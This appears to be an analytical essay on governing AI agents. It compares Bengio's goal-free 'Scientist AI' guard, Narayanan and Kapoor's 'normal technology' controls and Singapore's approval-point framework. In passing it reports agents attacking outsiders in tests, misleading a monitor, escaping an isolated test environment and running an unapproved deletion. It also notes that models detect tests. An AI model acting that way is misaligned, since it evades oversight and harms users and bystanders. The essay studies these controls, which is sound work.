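Mitchell and colleagues' position depends on people using the control they keep. It would be hard to defend if outcomes were regularly worse when people could step in, as Feng and colleagues think they might be with very complex material. Driverless cars are the nearest existing example, although a car that doesn't write its own code may fall outside the definition. For language-model agents with broad powers, the incidents of 2026 mostly support their position, since nobody was watching when agents attacked outsiders during tests.

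The boundary would also be hard to enforce, because any agent with a terminal can write and run code. A written instruction to stay within the task is a much weaker limit than a computer with no connection to the outside world.

### Systems that answer but don't act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and colleagues go further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that the usual ways of training agents could produce systems that deceive people or resist being switched off, because doing so helps with almost any goal. They propose building a "Scientist AI" instead, which would form theories about the world from data and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing any goal of its own.

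Such a system could also check the actions of an ordinary agent. Before each tool call, the surrounding software would use it to estimate the probability that the action would cause a given harm, and block the call if that probability exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of one in a thousand, the software would allow a £40 refund on a £40 kettle but block the deletion of a storage volume with a 5% chance of holding live data, even if the agent treated it as certain that the volume held only test files.

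The guard would need to be independent of the agent. If it relied on the agent's account of events, it could be misled, as Anthropic's monitor was in the software-library incident.

A system without goals can still become part of an agent. If it can predict which command is most likely to empty the complaints queue, a programmer needs only a simple loop that runs the command and queries the system again. The proposal therefore needs rules about what people may connect to the predictor. It also faces commercial pressure, since a company that wants refunds paid will prefer a system that pays them over one that estimates the consequences.

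Researchers could test the central claim by training predictors this way and checking whether their answers shift towards a particular outcome when the answers have consequences. Such a shift would cast doubt on the idea that the predictors have no goals. The case for giving up agents would also weaken if new models behaved well in situations they couldn't distinguish from real use. Newer Claude models take harmful actions less often, which is encouraging, but they are also better at noticing tests.

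### Relying on familiar controls

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both then at Princeton, think nothing so drastic will be necessary. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity, which took decades to change the economy because factories had to reorganise around it. They expect companies to adopt AI slowly where mistakes would be serious, and more and more jobs to consist of specifying and supervising what it does.

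Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there are options between a perfectly trustworthy system and a person approving each step. Engineers already limit a program's permissions to what its task requires, stop it automatically when it crosses a threshold, and audit what it has done. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect businesses to want these controls, since an agent that keeps making expensive mistakes isn't worth having.

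The recorded incidents give this view considerable support, because most of them involved excessive access. Anthropic's data also fit the prediction of slow adoption outside software, since no other field accounted for more than a few percent of tool calls. Adoption is much faster within software, where the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. METR's November results didn't surprise Kapoor, who told MIT Technology Review that he had expected models to fall short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

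The argument from business incentives is weaker when someone else pays for the mistakes, as welfare recipients did under Robodebt. Even Knight, which risked its own money, lacked a basic safeguard.

Well-designed controls might also fail. OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment, and this kind of evidence should worry Narayanan and Kapoor most. One escape doesn't show that isolation usually fails, but repeated escapes from controls that competent engineers had set up properly would suggest that agents aren't a normal technology in their sense. Rapid adoption in medicine or finance before anyone had tested the agents there would suggest the same.

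### Approval at selected points

Singapore has turned a similar approach into official guidance. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, announces a framework under which humans remain accountable for an agent's results. It advises organisations to choose suitable tasks and limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. They should also test the agent, restrict it to approved services, train its users, and define the significant points at which a person must approve an action.

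Choosing which calls need approval makes a large practical difference. Suppose the kettle shop's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day and one supervisor works eight hours. Approving every call would leave under three seconds for each. If only 0.8% of the calls needed approval, as in Anthropic's estimate for irreversible actions, the supervisor would have 80 decisions and six minutes for each, which is enough time to read the customer's letter.

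Choosing the right 80 is difficult. A rule that sends refunds above £100 to the supervisor would let through 1,000 mistaken refunds of £40, costing £40,000, so the shop would also need a daily limit on the total. The agent shouldn't decide which actions are risky. The one at PocketOS didn't ask before running its deletion command. Software that held every deletion for approval would have caught the command, however the agent had assessed the risk.

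The supervisor may still approve whatever appears on the screen, a tendency called automation bias that Singapore's ministry lists among the risks. The shop can measure this by mixing a few requests it knows are wrong with the real ones and counting how many the supervisor stops. A supervisor who did no better than Skitka's students would still stop about a third of the bad requests. That could justify the wages if each request stopped would have lost the shop a database, but hardly if each would have cost it £40.
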